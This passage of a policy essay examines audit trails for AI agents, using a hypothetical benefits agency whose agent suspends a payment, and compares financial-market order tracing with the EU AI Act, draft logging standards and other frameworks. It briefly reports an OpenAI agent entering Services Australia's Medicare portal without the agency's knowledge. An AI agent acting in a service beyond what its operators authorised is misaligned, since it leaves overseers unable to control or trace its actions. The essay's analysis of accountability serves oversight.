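If OpenAI, Tesla and the Post Office had published all their records, these disputes would have been much shorter, but publication would also have harmed people uninvolved in the disputes.

A useful log of the benefits agents contains private information. To show why the document agent suspended one claimant, the agency might keep the text of every file the agent opened, including medical letters and bank statements. Five years of such logs could include a million extracts from people's files. Most of those people will never complain, so they bear the risk of a leak for the benefit of the few who do. They may reasonably want the agency to delete the text once the time for an appeal has passed. The danger is that a fault may come to light after the text is gone. Capture's users learned of a possible fault decades after anyone would have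 thought of appealing.

The caseworker has her own reason to object. A record of how long she looked at each file is good evidence of whether she reviewed it, but it also lets a manager rank staff by speed. If the agency starts to discipline people who spend less than twenty seconds on a file, she can open each one, wait twenty seconds and approve it unread. Her viewing times will then look better but give an auditor less reliable evidence of review. The agency can reduce this problem by withholding viewing times from line managers unless someone disputes a particular decision.

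Suppliers object that records reveal how their products work. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box*, an article about prosecutors who use AI to sort evidence, notes that commercial secrecy may keep design details even from a system's users. The benefits agency might therefore be unable to disclose how the model ranks a doubtful payslip, even if it wanted to. Competitors could exploit a supplier's full instructions to its agents, but they would gain little from one claimant's log entry. The objection is therefore much stronger against publishing the design than against showing a claimant what the agent did in her case.

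Security is another reason to keep logs secret, since a detailed log can contain passwords or show an attacker which checks a system makes or omits. This may be one reason to withhold the Medicare logs from the public, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from an independent examiner. The affected site had also gone offline by the time outsiders asked for the logs.

### Partial access and its costs

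An organisation can answer many of these objections without refusing access altogether, but each compromise takes something from the auditor.

Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a record. The agency could give the lawyer its September log with the other claimants' names blacked out, to protect them while letting her count the suspensions that had no approval. But the agency decides what counts as sensitive, and if it also removes nationality, she cannot check whether the agent treated people of one nationality worse. Replacing each name with a consistent code would let her follow one person through several systems, although in a small town a code beside an age and a nationality may still identify someone. Redaction also changes an entry's hash, so the auditor cannot check the redacted entry against the original hash. If the software hashes each field separately, the agency can hide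 a name but disclose its hash, and the auditor can still check the whole entry. The agency has to set this up before it writes the log.

An organisation can also keep the text and give an outside body only its hash. In the Tesla case, a hash of the crash file held by an independent body would have shown the plaintiffs that the file existed, which was the first thing they needed to know, but it would not have given them the file. If the organisation deletes the original, an auditor with the hash can prove that something is missing but cannot work out what it contained.

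Escrow solves that problem by having a third party hold a full copy and release it under agreed conditions, such as a court order. If the crash file had been in escrow, the plaintiffs would not have had to search for a hacker. But an escrow agent can release only what it received, so if engineers record known faults in a separate notebook, the most useful document will be missing. The agent also becomes a target for thieves, and someone has to pay it for years to guard records that nobody may ever request.

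A court or regulator could examine the records in private. This protects secrets well but excludes the person most likely to recognise a mistake. A judge who reads that a payslip was missing has no reason to doubt it, but the claimant knows she sent it. Many Horizon entries would have looked normal to anyone but the sub-postmaster who knew the transaction had never happened. Courts sometimes admit one lawyer or expert for each side under a promise of secrecy. That person can test the records, but can't ask the claimant about an entry without revealing what it says. An agency should therefore let her see the entries about her own case, and reserve private examination for other people's data and the supplier's designs.

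Independent testing can sometimes take the place of access. In *United States v. Anderson*, a defendant asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked his DNA to a gun. The National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026) explains that a federal appeals court refused the request, relying on 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and on five unconnected programs that had produced a similar result. The Houston teachers had no comparable check on their scores. Independent testing works only when someone else can repeat the analysis, which is possible with a DNA mixture but not with the events of the Monday when the agents stopped the claimant's payment.

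None of these arrangements helps if the organisation doesn't produce the record at all. A court can then infer that the missing record would have hurt the case of the party that should have kept it. In the benefits claimant's case, an agency that couldn't produce an approval would have to proceed as if there was none. The inference will sometimes be wrong, because honest organisations lose files too, and it may encourage agencies to keep private information for longer than they should. Agencies can reduce that risk by keeping the approval and deleting the medical letter. The claimant can't protect herself in a similar way, because she has never seen the record and so can't preserve it.

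## How financial markets trace automated orders

In US securities markets, brokers and exchanges must report orders for shares and listed options to a shared database, whether a person or a program placed them. Regulators can therefore look up a disputed order even if the trading firm hasn't kept a record of it. This makes trading a good test of whether a rule against untraceable automated systems can work in practice.

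### Five months to reconstruct one afternoon

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell about 5% in five minutes, then recovered. More than 300 shares and funds fell by over 60%, and some that had just traded at $30 or more sold for a penny. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their final findings 147 days later, on 30 September.

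One large seller features prominently in those findings. Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the regulators' description of a program that Waddell & Reed, an investment company, used to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. Its target was 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If panic raised that volume from 10,000 contracts to 50,000, the target would rise from 900 to 4,500, even if prices were collapsing. But Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and pointed out that markets were already nervous and buyers scarce when the program started.

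To explain the crash, regulators had to find out when buyers disappeared from each market. The CFTC had a detailed analysis of the E-Mini contract by early July. Shares took longer because they traded in many places, each with its own records. According to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the two main obstacles were that staff could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. Staff eventually combined more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, which covered an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders.

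Finding the customer behind an order was also slow. The exchanges' records identified brokers but not their customers, so investigators had to request customer data separately and match it by hand. To find the exact time of a trade, they had to get another set of records from the broker, and some gave up trying. Someone who spread a scheme across several brokers was especially hard to catch, because the records didn't show that the orders came from the same person.

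In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to create the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). They did not report it fully implemented until July 2024.

### One order in the American database

Suppose a European trading firm uses a program to buy shares in an American company. The program sends a US broker an order for 10,000 shares at no more than $30 each. In simplified form, the broker and the exchange would report:

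| Time | Reported by | Event | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:12:07.001 | Broker | Receives the order | Customer's account identifier; order number B-501; buy 10,000 at up to $30 |
| 10:12:07.004 | Broker | Sends part of the order to an exchange | B-501; routing number R-77; 6,000 shares; the exchange's identifier |
| 10:12:07.005 | Exchange | Receives that part | R-77; the exchange's own number X-9; the broker's identifier |
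| 10:12:07.006 | Exchange | Carries out the trade | X-9; 6,000 shares at $29.99 |
| 10:12:31.200 | Broker | Cancels the other 4,000 | B-501; who gave the instruction |

The SEC first proposed that an order should keep one identifier throughout its life. The final rule instead lets the database link the reports after it receives them. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain". In the example, reports from both the broker and the exchange include R-77, so the database can connect B-501 to X-9 and give every event the same CAT order number. The common audit trail that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for agents would need every participant to pass along the same identifier. The American system needs only each pair of neighbouring participants to share an identifier, but a missing report can still break the chain.

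The database also links a customer's accounts by assigning them all one customer identifier, even if they are held at five brokers under five account identifiers. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the broker converts an individual customer's social security number into a coded value, and a separate part of the database converts that value again. Regulators can then follow her trading across all five brokers without knowing her name. If they need her name, they ask a broker that reported one of the accounts. The definition of "customer" includes both the account's owner and anyone authorised to give trading instructions for it.

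The trail in this example ends at the European firm. The order details that the SEC listed in 2012 include the desk that handled an order inside the broker, but not the program that generated it. If the firm runs 40 programs, regulators have to ask the firm which one bought the shares. The database also leaves out futures, so it would not contain the E-Mini orders from the 2010 crash.

### Naming the algorithm in Europe

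The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/590 goes a step further inside the firm. When an investment firm reports a transaction to its regulator, it has to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. Suppose the same firm now buys 6,000 shares for itself on a Paris exchange of which it is a member. Its report would include:

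| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Executing firm | The firm's legal entity identifier | The firm that made the trade |
| Buyer | The same identifier | The firm bought for itself, not for a client |
| Transaction details | The share, time, quantity, price and venue | What it bought, when and where |
| Investment decision within firm | ALGO-VALUE-07 | The program that decided to buy |
| Execution within firm | ALGO-ROUTE-12 | The program that chose how and where to buy |

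The firm's report on a trade contains a label for the algorithm that made the decision, or a code identifying the employee if a person made it. The firm chooses the algorithms' labels, but each must be unique to a set of code or a trading strategy, and the firm has to use it consistently. It can't reuse an old program's label for a new one.

People and programs often share the work of executing an order. For example, a trader might choose the exchange while a program chooses when to buy. The firm must then use criteria it set beforehand to determine which of them was primarily responsible for the execution, so it can't choose which to blame after a bad trade. It could still write criteria that favour naming the program, which would leave fewer employees named in its reports.

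"ALGO-VALUE-07" identifies only an algorithm, so the firm's own records have to link it to the people accountable for it. A companion regulation, 2017/589, requires clear lines of accountability for algorithmic trading. It also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order it sends to a trading venue. In the example, the firm's register might show that its head of trading approved the current version on 14 September, with a limit of 20,000 shares per order, and that a particular trader was supervising it on the day of the order.

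The regulator relies on the firm for this last link, much as the claimant's lawyer relies on the benefits agency. But the regulator knows from the label which record to request, and it can penalise a firm that has not kept it. If a trader overrides the program and the firm's software still reports the program's label, the record can be misleading.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC published its audit trail rule in the Federal Register on 1 August 2012. That morning Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

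Knight had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out its customers' orders. On the eighth, the orders activated an old function that kept buying and selling because it no longer tracked when an order was complete. Knight's system produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

The exchanges could see which member was sending the orders, so nobody needed an audit trail to find the firm responsible. A complete trail would not have prevented Knight's losses either. The rule published that day gives brokers until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report an order, which would have been almost a day after the losses. The SEC had first proposed real-time reporting but dropped this after objections. Even real-time reports would have helped only if someone had read them and stopped the orders. Before the market opened, Knight's own system had sent staff 97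 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

Tracing helped to hold Knight to account afterwards, but a working check on each order before it reached the exchange could have limited or even prevented the loss. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits or appeared to be mistakes. Knight was the broker that should have applied these checks to the orders from its own malfunctioning software. The SEC found its controls inadequate, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

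### Cost, security and privacy

The American database has survived, but objections have changed what it contains, how quickly it works and who pays for it.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year. The budget initially approved for 2025 was more than $248 million. Much of the difference came from volume. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the database received 154 trillion events in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget is about $1.60 per million events, compared with about $3.80 per million records in the original plan. The total still matters to the exchanges and brokers that pay it.

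The SEC responded by allowing records to be delivered later and deleted sooner. *Declawing The CAT* (2025), by the law firm Katten, explains that the database previously had to supply a provisional chain of events by 9 p.m. on the day after a trade. An SEC order in 2025 required only the final chain, due on the fifth day, unless a regulator asked for an earlier one. The order also allowed the operator to delete data after five years instead of six. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) reduced this to three years and relaxed the requirement to reprocess late records. Investigators who learn of a scheme four years later may have to rely on whatever records the brokers have kept.

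Brokers and others also worried that a central database of investors' names and trades would attract thieves. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that collecting the personal information violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. In 2020 the SEC ended the collection of social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for most American individuals. In January 2026 it extended that change to all customers and ordered the deletion of the personal information already in the database.

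According to Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet*, the SEC kept the anonymous customer identifier and adopted a cheaper way to generate it in March 2026. This is a sensible compromise, because regulators can detect suspicious trading without names and need a name only once they have a suspect. But getting the name takes time, since brokers normally have ten business days to answer requests through the older system that still supplies names. In 2012 the SEC wanted faster records partly so that it could freeze a scheme's profits before the culprits moved them abroad, which they could do about three days after the trades.

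The most important court decision came in July 2025, when the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the SEC's 2023 funding arrangement for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the main reason was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share of the cost to brokers. The replacement, approved in March 2026, splits the CAT cost of each trade equally between the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. It also bars the exchanges from introducing a new fee that passes their share directly to their members.

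A separate class action in Texas challenges the database itself as unconstitutional. Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* reports that the judge paused the case in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system. He later extended the pause to July 2026.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the database and pay its own costs of running it with money appropriated by Congress. Brokers and exchanges would continue to report substantially the same information. SIFMA, a trade body for brokers, had argued for direct control in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had urged the SEC not to dismantle the system any further. The proposal largely satisfies both groups, but the SEC must still consider public comments before adopting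 a final rule.

### What general-purpose agents lack

Tracing works in financial markets partly because every order has to reach an exchange through a regulated firm. Exchanges deal with their members, and everyone else has to go through a broker. If a program causes problems, regulators can start with a firm that could lose its licence. By contrast, anyone can usually run a general-purpose agent without a licence, and a public website will often accept its requests without knowing who runs it. An OpenAI agent entered Services Australia's Medicare portal, and the agency learned of this only because OpenAI told it.

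Trading firms also record a small set of standard events. They can place, route, change, cancel or execute an order, and each event has specified fields and a time from a synchronised clock. An AI agent, by contrast, may write an email, edit a spreadsheet and close a benefits file within a minute, through three services that describe their users differently. A common format for everything agents do would be far harder to agree on than the one for share orders, which took years. Narrower formats are more realistic. For example, benefits agencies could agree on how to record a suspension, a reduction or a restored payment, just as signed mandates give shopping agents a standard way to record what a customer has authorised.

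A broker can also reject an order before it takes effect. Many agents face no such check, because each service they use verifies only that the account has permission. The benefits agency could make its payment system refuse any suspension without a supervisor's approval, but it has chosen not to. Its other limits would be cruder than a broker's, because a broker can cap the money at risk, while the harm from a suspended payment depends on the claimant's circumstances. A cap of 20 suspensions an hour would stop an agent that malfunctioned as Knight's software did, but would still allow the one wrongful suspension that left the claimant without her rent.

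## What laws and standards require AI systems to record

An investment firm in the European Union must tell its regulator which person or program decided on each trade. The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems, including some that decide who receives public benefits, but for most of them it does not list what a log must contain. So a benefits agency could obey the Act's logging rules and still be unable to prove who authorised the suspension of someone's benefits.

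### Logs for three purposes

The logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including granting, reducing and revoking public benefits. Surapani and colleagues point out that Article 6 exempts some listed systems, such as those that do not materially influence a decision. The agency's sorting agent might be exempt if it only put files in order, but the document agent would not be, because it stops payments. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, the exemption is hard to claim for any agent that calls tools and acts on the results by itself.

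The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the supplier is the provider and the agency is the deployer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that each organisation must decide for itself which role it has and whether its use is high-risk.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

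- identifying situations in which the system may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, or may change in a way that its original assessment did not foresee
- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The supplier could serve the first purpose by logging the reason for each suspension, the second by logging errors and the model version, and the third by showing staff how many payments the agents stop each day, all without recording the caseworker's name.

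Recital 71, part of the Act's explanatory text, has a similar emphasis. As quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), it lists three reasons for keeping records: to trace high-risk systems, to verify that they comply with the Act and to monitor how they operate. This follows product safety law, which is concerned with whether a product works as its maker promised, whereas the claimant needs to know who stopped her money.

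### The people a log must name

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. For these systems, the log must include at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system checked
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

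The last item supports a rule in Article 14(5), which Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), quotes in its record-keeping guide. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. Where the rule applies, an auditor can use the log to check compliance. If a match led to an arrest and the log lists only one person as having confirmed it, that shows a breach.

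If benefits agencies had to follow the same rule, the lawyer would have two people to question about the suspension. But even a biometric log has to name only the people who checked the match, not the person who ordered the search. If a security manager searched for his former partner without permission, the log would include the two colleagues who correctly confirmed her face but could omit him.

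Software companies may find it difficult to record individual people. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for recording what language models do, partly to meet Article 12. The tool let staff trace errors that customers reported, but the log identified only the customer's organisation, not the individual user. To name the people who verified results, the company would have to change how users sign in and how it logs their activity, which could conflict with data privacy. If the benefits agency's supplier had built its log this way, the entry would name the agency, which the claimant already knows, but not the caseworker or the supervisor.

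### How long the logs last

Article 13 requires the provider to explain how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. If the supplier explained this properly, someone at the agency should be able to tell the lawyer what "connector-prod" is.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For a suspension on 5 October 2026, the six-month minimum would end on 5 April 2027. If the claimant first tried the agency's complaints process and found a lawyer in May, the log might already have been deleted. She could argue that a period shorter than a typical dispute was never appropriate for a system that stops people's income. AESIA's guide advises organisations not to destroy records involved in a legal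 process until someone authorises it, but that helps her only if the process starts before the records are deleted.

The phrase "under their control" leaves another gap. If a separate company hosts the connector, the connector's log may be outside both the supplier's and the agency's control. Article 12 does not cover the payment system's own record if that system is ordinary software and not part of the AI system. An auditor would want that record most, because the agents do not write it.

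Article 26 also requires a deployer to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and suspend the system's use. If the agency noticed a series of wrongful suspensions, it might have to switch off the document agent.

### What the claimant can ask for

None of these articles gives the claimant a right to see the log. Article 86 gives people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The agency could satisfy this with a letter stating that an AI system found no payslip and that the agency then suspended the claim.

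EU data protection law also lets people obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them, which can include log entries. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the searches, but not to the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights effectively. The benefits claimant could probably learn when the document agent opened her file and why, but she might have to argue for the name of the person who started it. Surapani and colleagues add that no shared mechanism brings the evidence together when a task involves several organisations.

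### A sixteen-month delay

The claimant in the example could not yet rely on Article 12. It was due to apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, two months before her suspension, but a 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed it. According to *Agentic process evidence*, the high-risk requirements, including Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

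The technical standards were far from ready, which supporters of a delay could cite as a reason for it. But the agency can use its agents in the meantime, and if it doesn't log their actions in 2026, it will have no log of them in 2028.

### Two readings of "traceability"

Article 12 requires a level of "traceability of the functioning" of a system that suits its purpose. Surapani and colleagues interpret this broadly and conclude that reconstructing the chain of authorisation is a legal obligation for high-risk agents, including some in essential public services. They note that the Act prescribes outcomes and leaves the technical design to the provider.

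A draft European standard, the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines traceability under Article 12 more narrowly, as being able to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For example, the benefits log might show that the approved version of the document agent ran on Monday and suspended a claim because it found no payslip. If the supplier sells the agent for that purpose, the log could meet the definition without showing who authorised the suspension.

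The narrower reading fits the wording of Article 12 better, since "functioning" describes what a system does, not who permitted it. But the first of the article's three purposes gives the broader reading some support. An agent that can stop someone's income without a valid approval is a risk to that person's rights, and only a log that includes approvals can show when this happens. A provider that has identified this risk would have a good reason, and arguably a duty, to log approvals. Whether the claimant benefits from such a log may depend on whether the provider identified the risk in its assessment.

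*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) finds a firmer basis in Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. It argues that a log can meet the recording duty as written and still fail to support oversight. For example, a list of suspensions doesn't show a supervisor which ones are waiting for her approval. It also warns that even a well-structured record is only evidence of compliance with Article 14, so the agency would still have to show that the supervisor could intervene.

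### The unfinished standards

A provider who follows a European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the standard is cited in the Official Journal of the EU. Two standards on logging, both still drafts, could eventually have this effect.

The CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, went out to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the final version on 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the Annex III date. The draft relies on a second standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Its European edition is due two weeks later, on 14 June 2027. National bodies voted on a draft of ISO/IEC 24970 between November 2025 and February 2026.

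Although the CEN draft defines traceability narrowly, two of its provisions would help the claimant. It defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. If the agency's rules require an approval before every suspension, a missing approval could therefore count as an event to log, which would avoid leaving an ambiguous blank field. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to make sure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A claimant who lost her flat eight months after the suspension would have a better chance of finding the log than under a six-month minimum.

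The ISO/IEC draft gives more detail on what triggers a log entry, listing events such as a user's request, its outcome, an error, a possible attack and human intervention. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists user identifiers among the information to log "where privacy permits". The draft would also have each organisation control who can read, write or delete logs. It has separate clauses on access for the AI system's provider, its users and third parties. But a "user" here is an organisation or other body that uses AI products, so the claimant would be a third party. According to VDE, third parties get access only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. An auditing firm could meet these conditions more easily than a private individual.

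According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is realistic, but it means that a missing log field may be discovered only after an unforeseen failure has harmed someone.

Until the standards are final, providers can use guides such as AESIA's. That guide is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to revise it to reflect the Omnibus. Its list of common log contents is more useful to the lawyer than Article 12 because it includes the model's version and settings, its inputs and outputs, and information about users' authorisation. In an example about software that recommends employees for promotion, the guide suggests recording the user behind each action to make the actions fully traceable and help detect discrimination. But the general list requires only the identity of "the user or system" that logged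 the event, so an entry naming "document-agent" would be enough.

The guide also recommends protecting records against unauthorised changes, which Article 12 does not mention, and recording who has opened them. The Help Net Security article, whose writer is developing a product that signs agents' logs, argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it without detection. That goes too far, because an unprotected log can still be strong evidence against the agency that kept it.

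### Failures between people and agents

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that even a detailed technical log misses many serious failures. Current logs typically record inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper contends that things often go wrong between people and systems instead, for example because nobody is clear about who has which role or because a person who is supposed to supervise does not. It proposes recording six more kinds of information, which might look like this in the benefits agency:

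| What the log would record | A possible entry |
|---|---|
| Transitions of authority | The sorting agent passes on the file, with permission to recommend a suspension but not to order one |
| Declared and observed role | The supplier describes the document agent as an adviser, but it stopped a payment |
| Oversight checkpoints | The supervisor opened the recommendation at 10.07 and refused it at 10.09 |
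| Signs of shared understanding | The agent asked whether "deal with" included stopping payments, and the caseworker answered no |
| Repair of misunderstandings | The caseworker corrected the agent after it misread a date |
| Ownership of the final decision | The supervisor decides whether to suspend the claim |

The fourth entry would be particularly valuable because no token or permission could show what the caseworker meant by her instruction. The last entry is riskier, because if the software automatically enters her name as the owner of every decision, people could blame her without any evidence in the log that she decided anything.

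The paper calls ordinary logs "conformance-insufficient" for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, meaning that they do not meet Article 12. This claim depends on the broader reading of traceability, whereas the CEN draft's definition supports a narrower one. The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada chatbot case. These examples don't show how often failures of delegation cause harm, and the Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible based on a screenshot, without the kind of record the paper proposes. The paper is more persuasive about what a good log should contain than about what the law already requires.

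*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that when several agents share the work, there may be no single log that captures the whole decision. It proposes a shared format for passing traces between agents, similar to the common audit trail described earlier, but leaves the format's specification to future work.

### When an American agency must stop

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 12. The closest instrument for federal agencies is M-25-21, an April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train their operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give people affected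 by the systems' decisions access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

The memo gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. Agencies must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. Small pilots can also be exempt.

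This resembles the conditional bar on untraceable systems defended earlier, because an agency must stop using a system unless it meets certain conditions or justifies an exception. But traceability is not one of the conditions. An agency could test its agents, train its staff and offer appeals without recording who authorised each suspension. The agency's own official also decides on exceptions, though earlier sections gave reasons to want someone independent to decide. The memo would bind the Social Security Administration, but it would not directly bind a state agency that runs its own food-assistance pilot.

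### Naming a manager in British finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) starts with who is accountable and leaves more of the technical detail to firms. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA proposed no new rules and expects firms to apply the existing ones. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, which left staff with no clear way to raise or challenge a problem. Others lacked a formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, so their uses of AI were not fully documented or auditable.

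Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to map where they use AI, including through suppliers. It says the regulator is likely to ask who oversees each model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. A register that names a manager for each agent would help a firm answer, but, like the IT manager's list in the benefits agency, it would not show who asked an agent to act on a particular day.

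A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, reported in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), found that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents. Most of those agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The result describes only the firms that took part.

In November the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the system. Firms also have to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank would need to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. The claimant's lawyer asked similar questions, but the FCA has not yet settled how firms should record the answers. Legal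 500 reports that the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework that would cover agents' identity and delegated authority.

### Voluntary frameworks and the identity of agents

Older voluntary frameworks leave similar gaps. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that organisations document who is responsible for managing AI risks, monitor systems in use and let people appeal against their results. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and outside bodies can certify that it does so. One of its controls requires the organisation to decide when to keep event logs, and at a minimum to keep them while a system is in use. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. If the benefits agency's supplier were certified,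 the lawyer would therefore know that the supplier manages its AI in an orderly way, but not whether the log contains approvals.

Work that began in 2026 deals more directly with agents. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has launched a standards initiative for agents, and NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is examining how to identify, authenticate and authorise software that acts by itself. Neither yet requires agencies to do anything. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where anyone could look up an agent's developer and capabilities. This could have helped Services Australia find out whose agent was on its website, but it would not have shown who gave the agent its task.

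Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), also voluntary, recommends extending identity management to agents to track what each one does and establish who is accountable for it. Researchers, officials and AI companies discussed how to manage the risks of agents at the second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which Singapore hosted in May 2026. The ten resulting principles go further than any binding rule considered here. Under the principle of traceable identity, an agent should carry verifiable proof of who authorised it and what it may do. Under the auditability principle, developers should build the agent to log its tool calls, their results and its reasoning, and deployers should protect the log against undetected changes. The principles also recommend letting end users inspect what an agent did on their behalf. In the benefits agency, this would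 help the caseworker, who is the user, but not the claimant.

The AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist from the non-profit software security group OWASP, is more precise about approvals. *Agentic process evidence* quotes its requirement that, for security-critical actions an AI system initiates, the log should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. Those details would have given the lawyer most of what the agency's log left out. The laws described here don't require the agency or its supplier to follow this requirement, but the agency could write it into their contract.

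### The benefits suspension under each instrument

The table below applies the main instruments to the suspended payment. No single agency would fall under all of them, so each row assumes an organisation that the instrument covers. "Recommended" includes the requirements of drafts and voluntary standards, which are binding only if a contract or another rule makes them so.

| Instrument | Record of the action | Authorising person | Delegation chain | Protection against alteration | Access for the claimant |
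|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Binding | Absent, on the narrower reading | Absent, on the narrower reading | Absent from Article 12 | Binding for an explanation; absent for the log |
| Draft prEN 18229-1 | Recommended | Absent as a general field | Absent; no separate clause | Recommended | Absent; no separate clause |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24970 | Recommended | Recommended in part, as a user identifier | Absent; no separate clause | Recommended | Recommended in part, as a third party with permission |
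| AESIA's guide | Recommended | Recommended in part; a system's name can be enough | Absent | Recommended | Absent |
| US memo M-25-21 | Absent as a general duty | Absent | Absent | Absent | Binding for review and appeal, where appropriate; absent for the log |
| NIST's risk framework | Recommended in general terms | Absent; covers roles only | Absent; work on agents continues | Absent as a specific measure | Recommended for appeals; absent for the log |
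| ISO/IEC 42001 | Recommended | Absent; covers roles only | Absent | Recommended in general terms | Recommended for reporting harm; absent for the log |
| Singapore's framework and the May 2026 principles | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent; covers the agent's user |
| FCA guidance | Recommended; existing record rules bind | Binding for an accountable manager; absent for each action | Absent; framework planned | No new rule; existing record rules apply | Recommended for explanations; absent for the log |

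Every entry for the delegation chain is either "absent" or voluntary, so even an agency that takes its duties seriously may be unable to show who approved an action. Suppose its log shows that the document agent, running the approved version of its model, suspended claim C-20817 at 10.12 because it found no proof of income. The agency keeps the entry for a year, its instructions explain every field, and an inspector who applies the CEN draft's definition finds nothing wrong. The lawyer then asks who approved the suspension, and nobody can tell her. The inspector's finding doesn't help, because it would have been the same with or without an approval.

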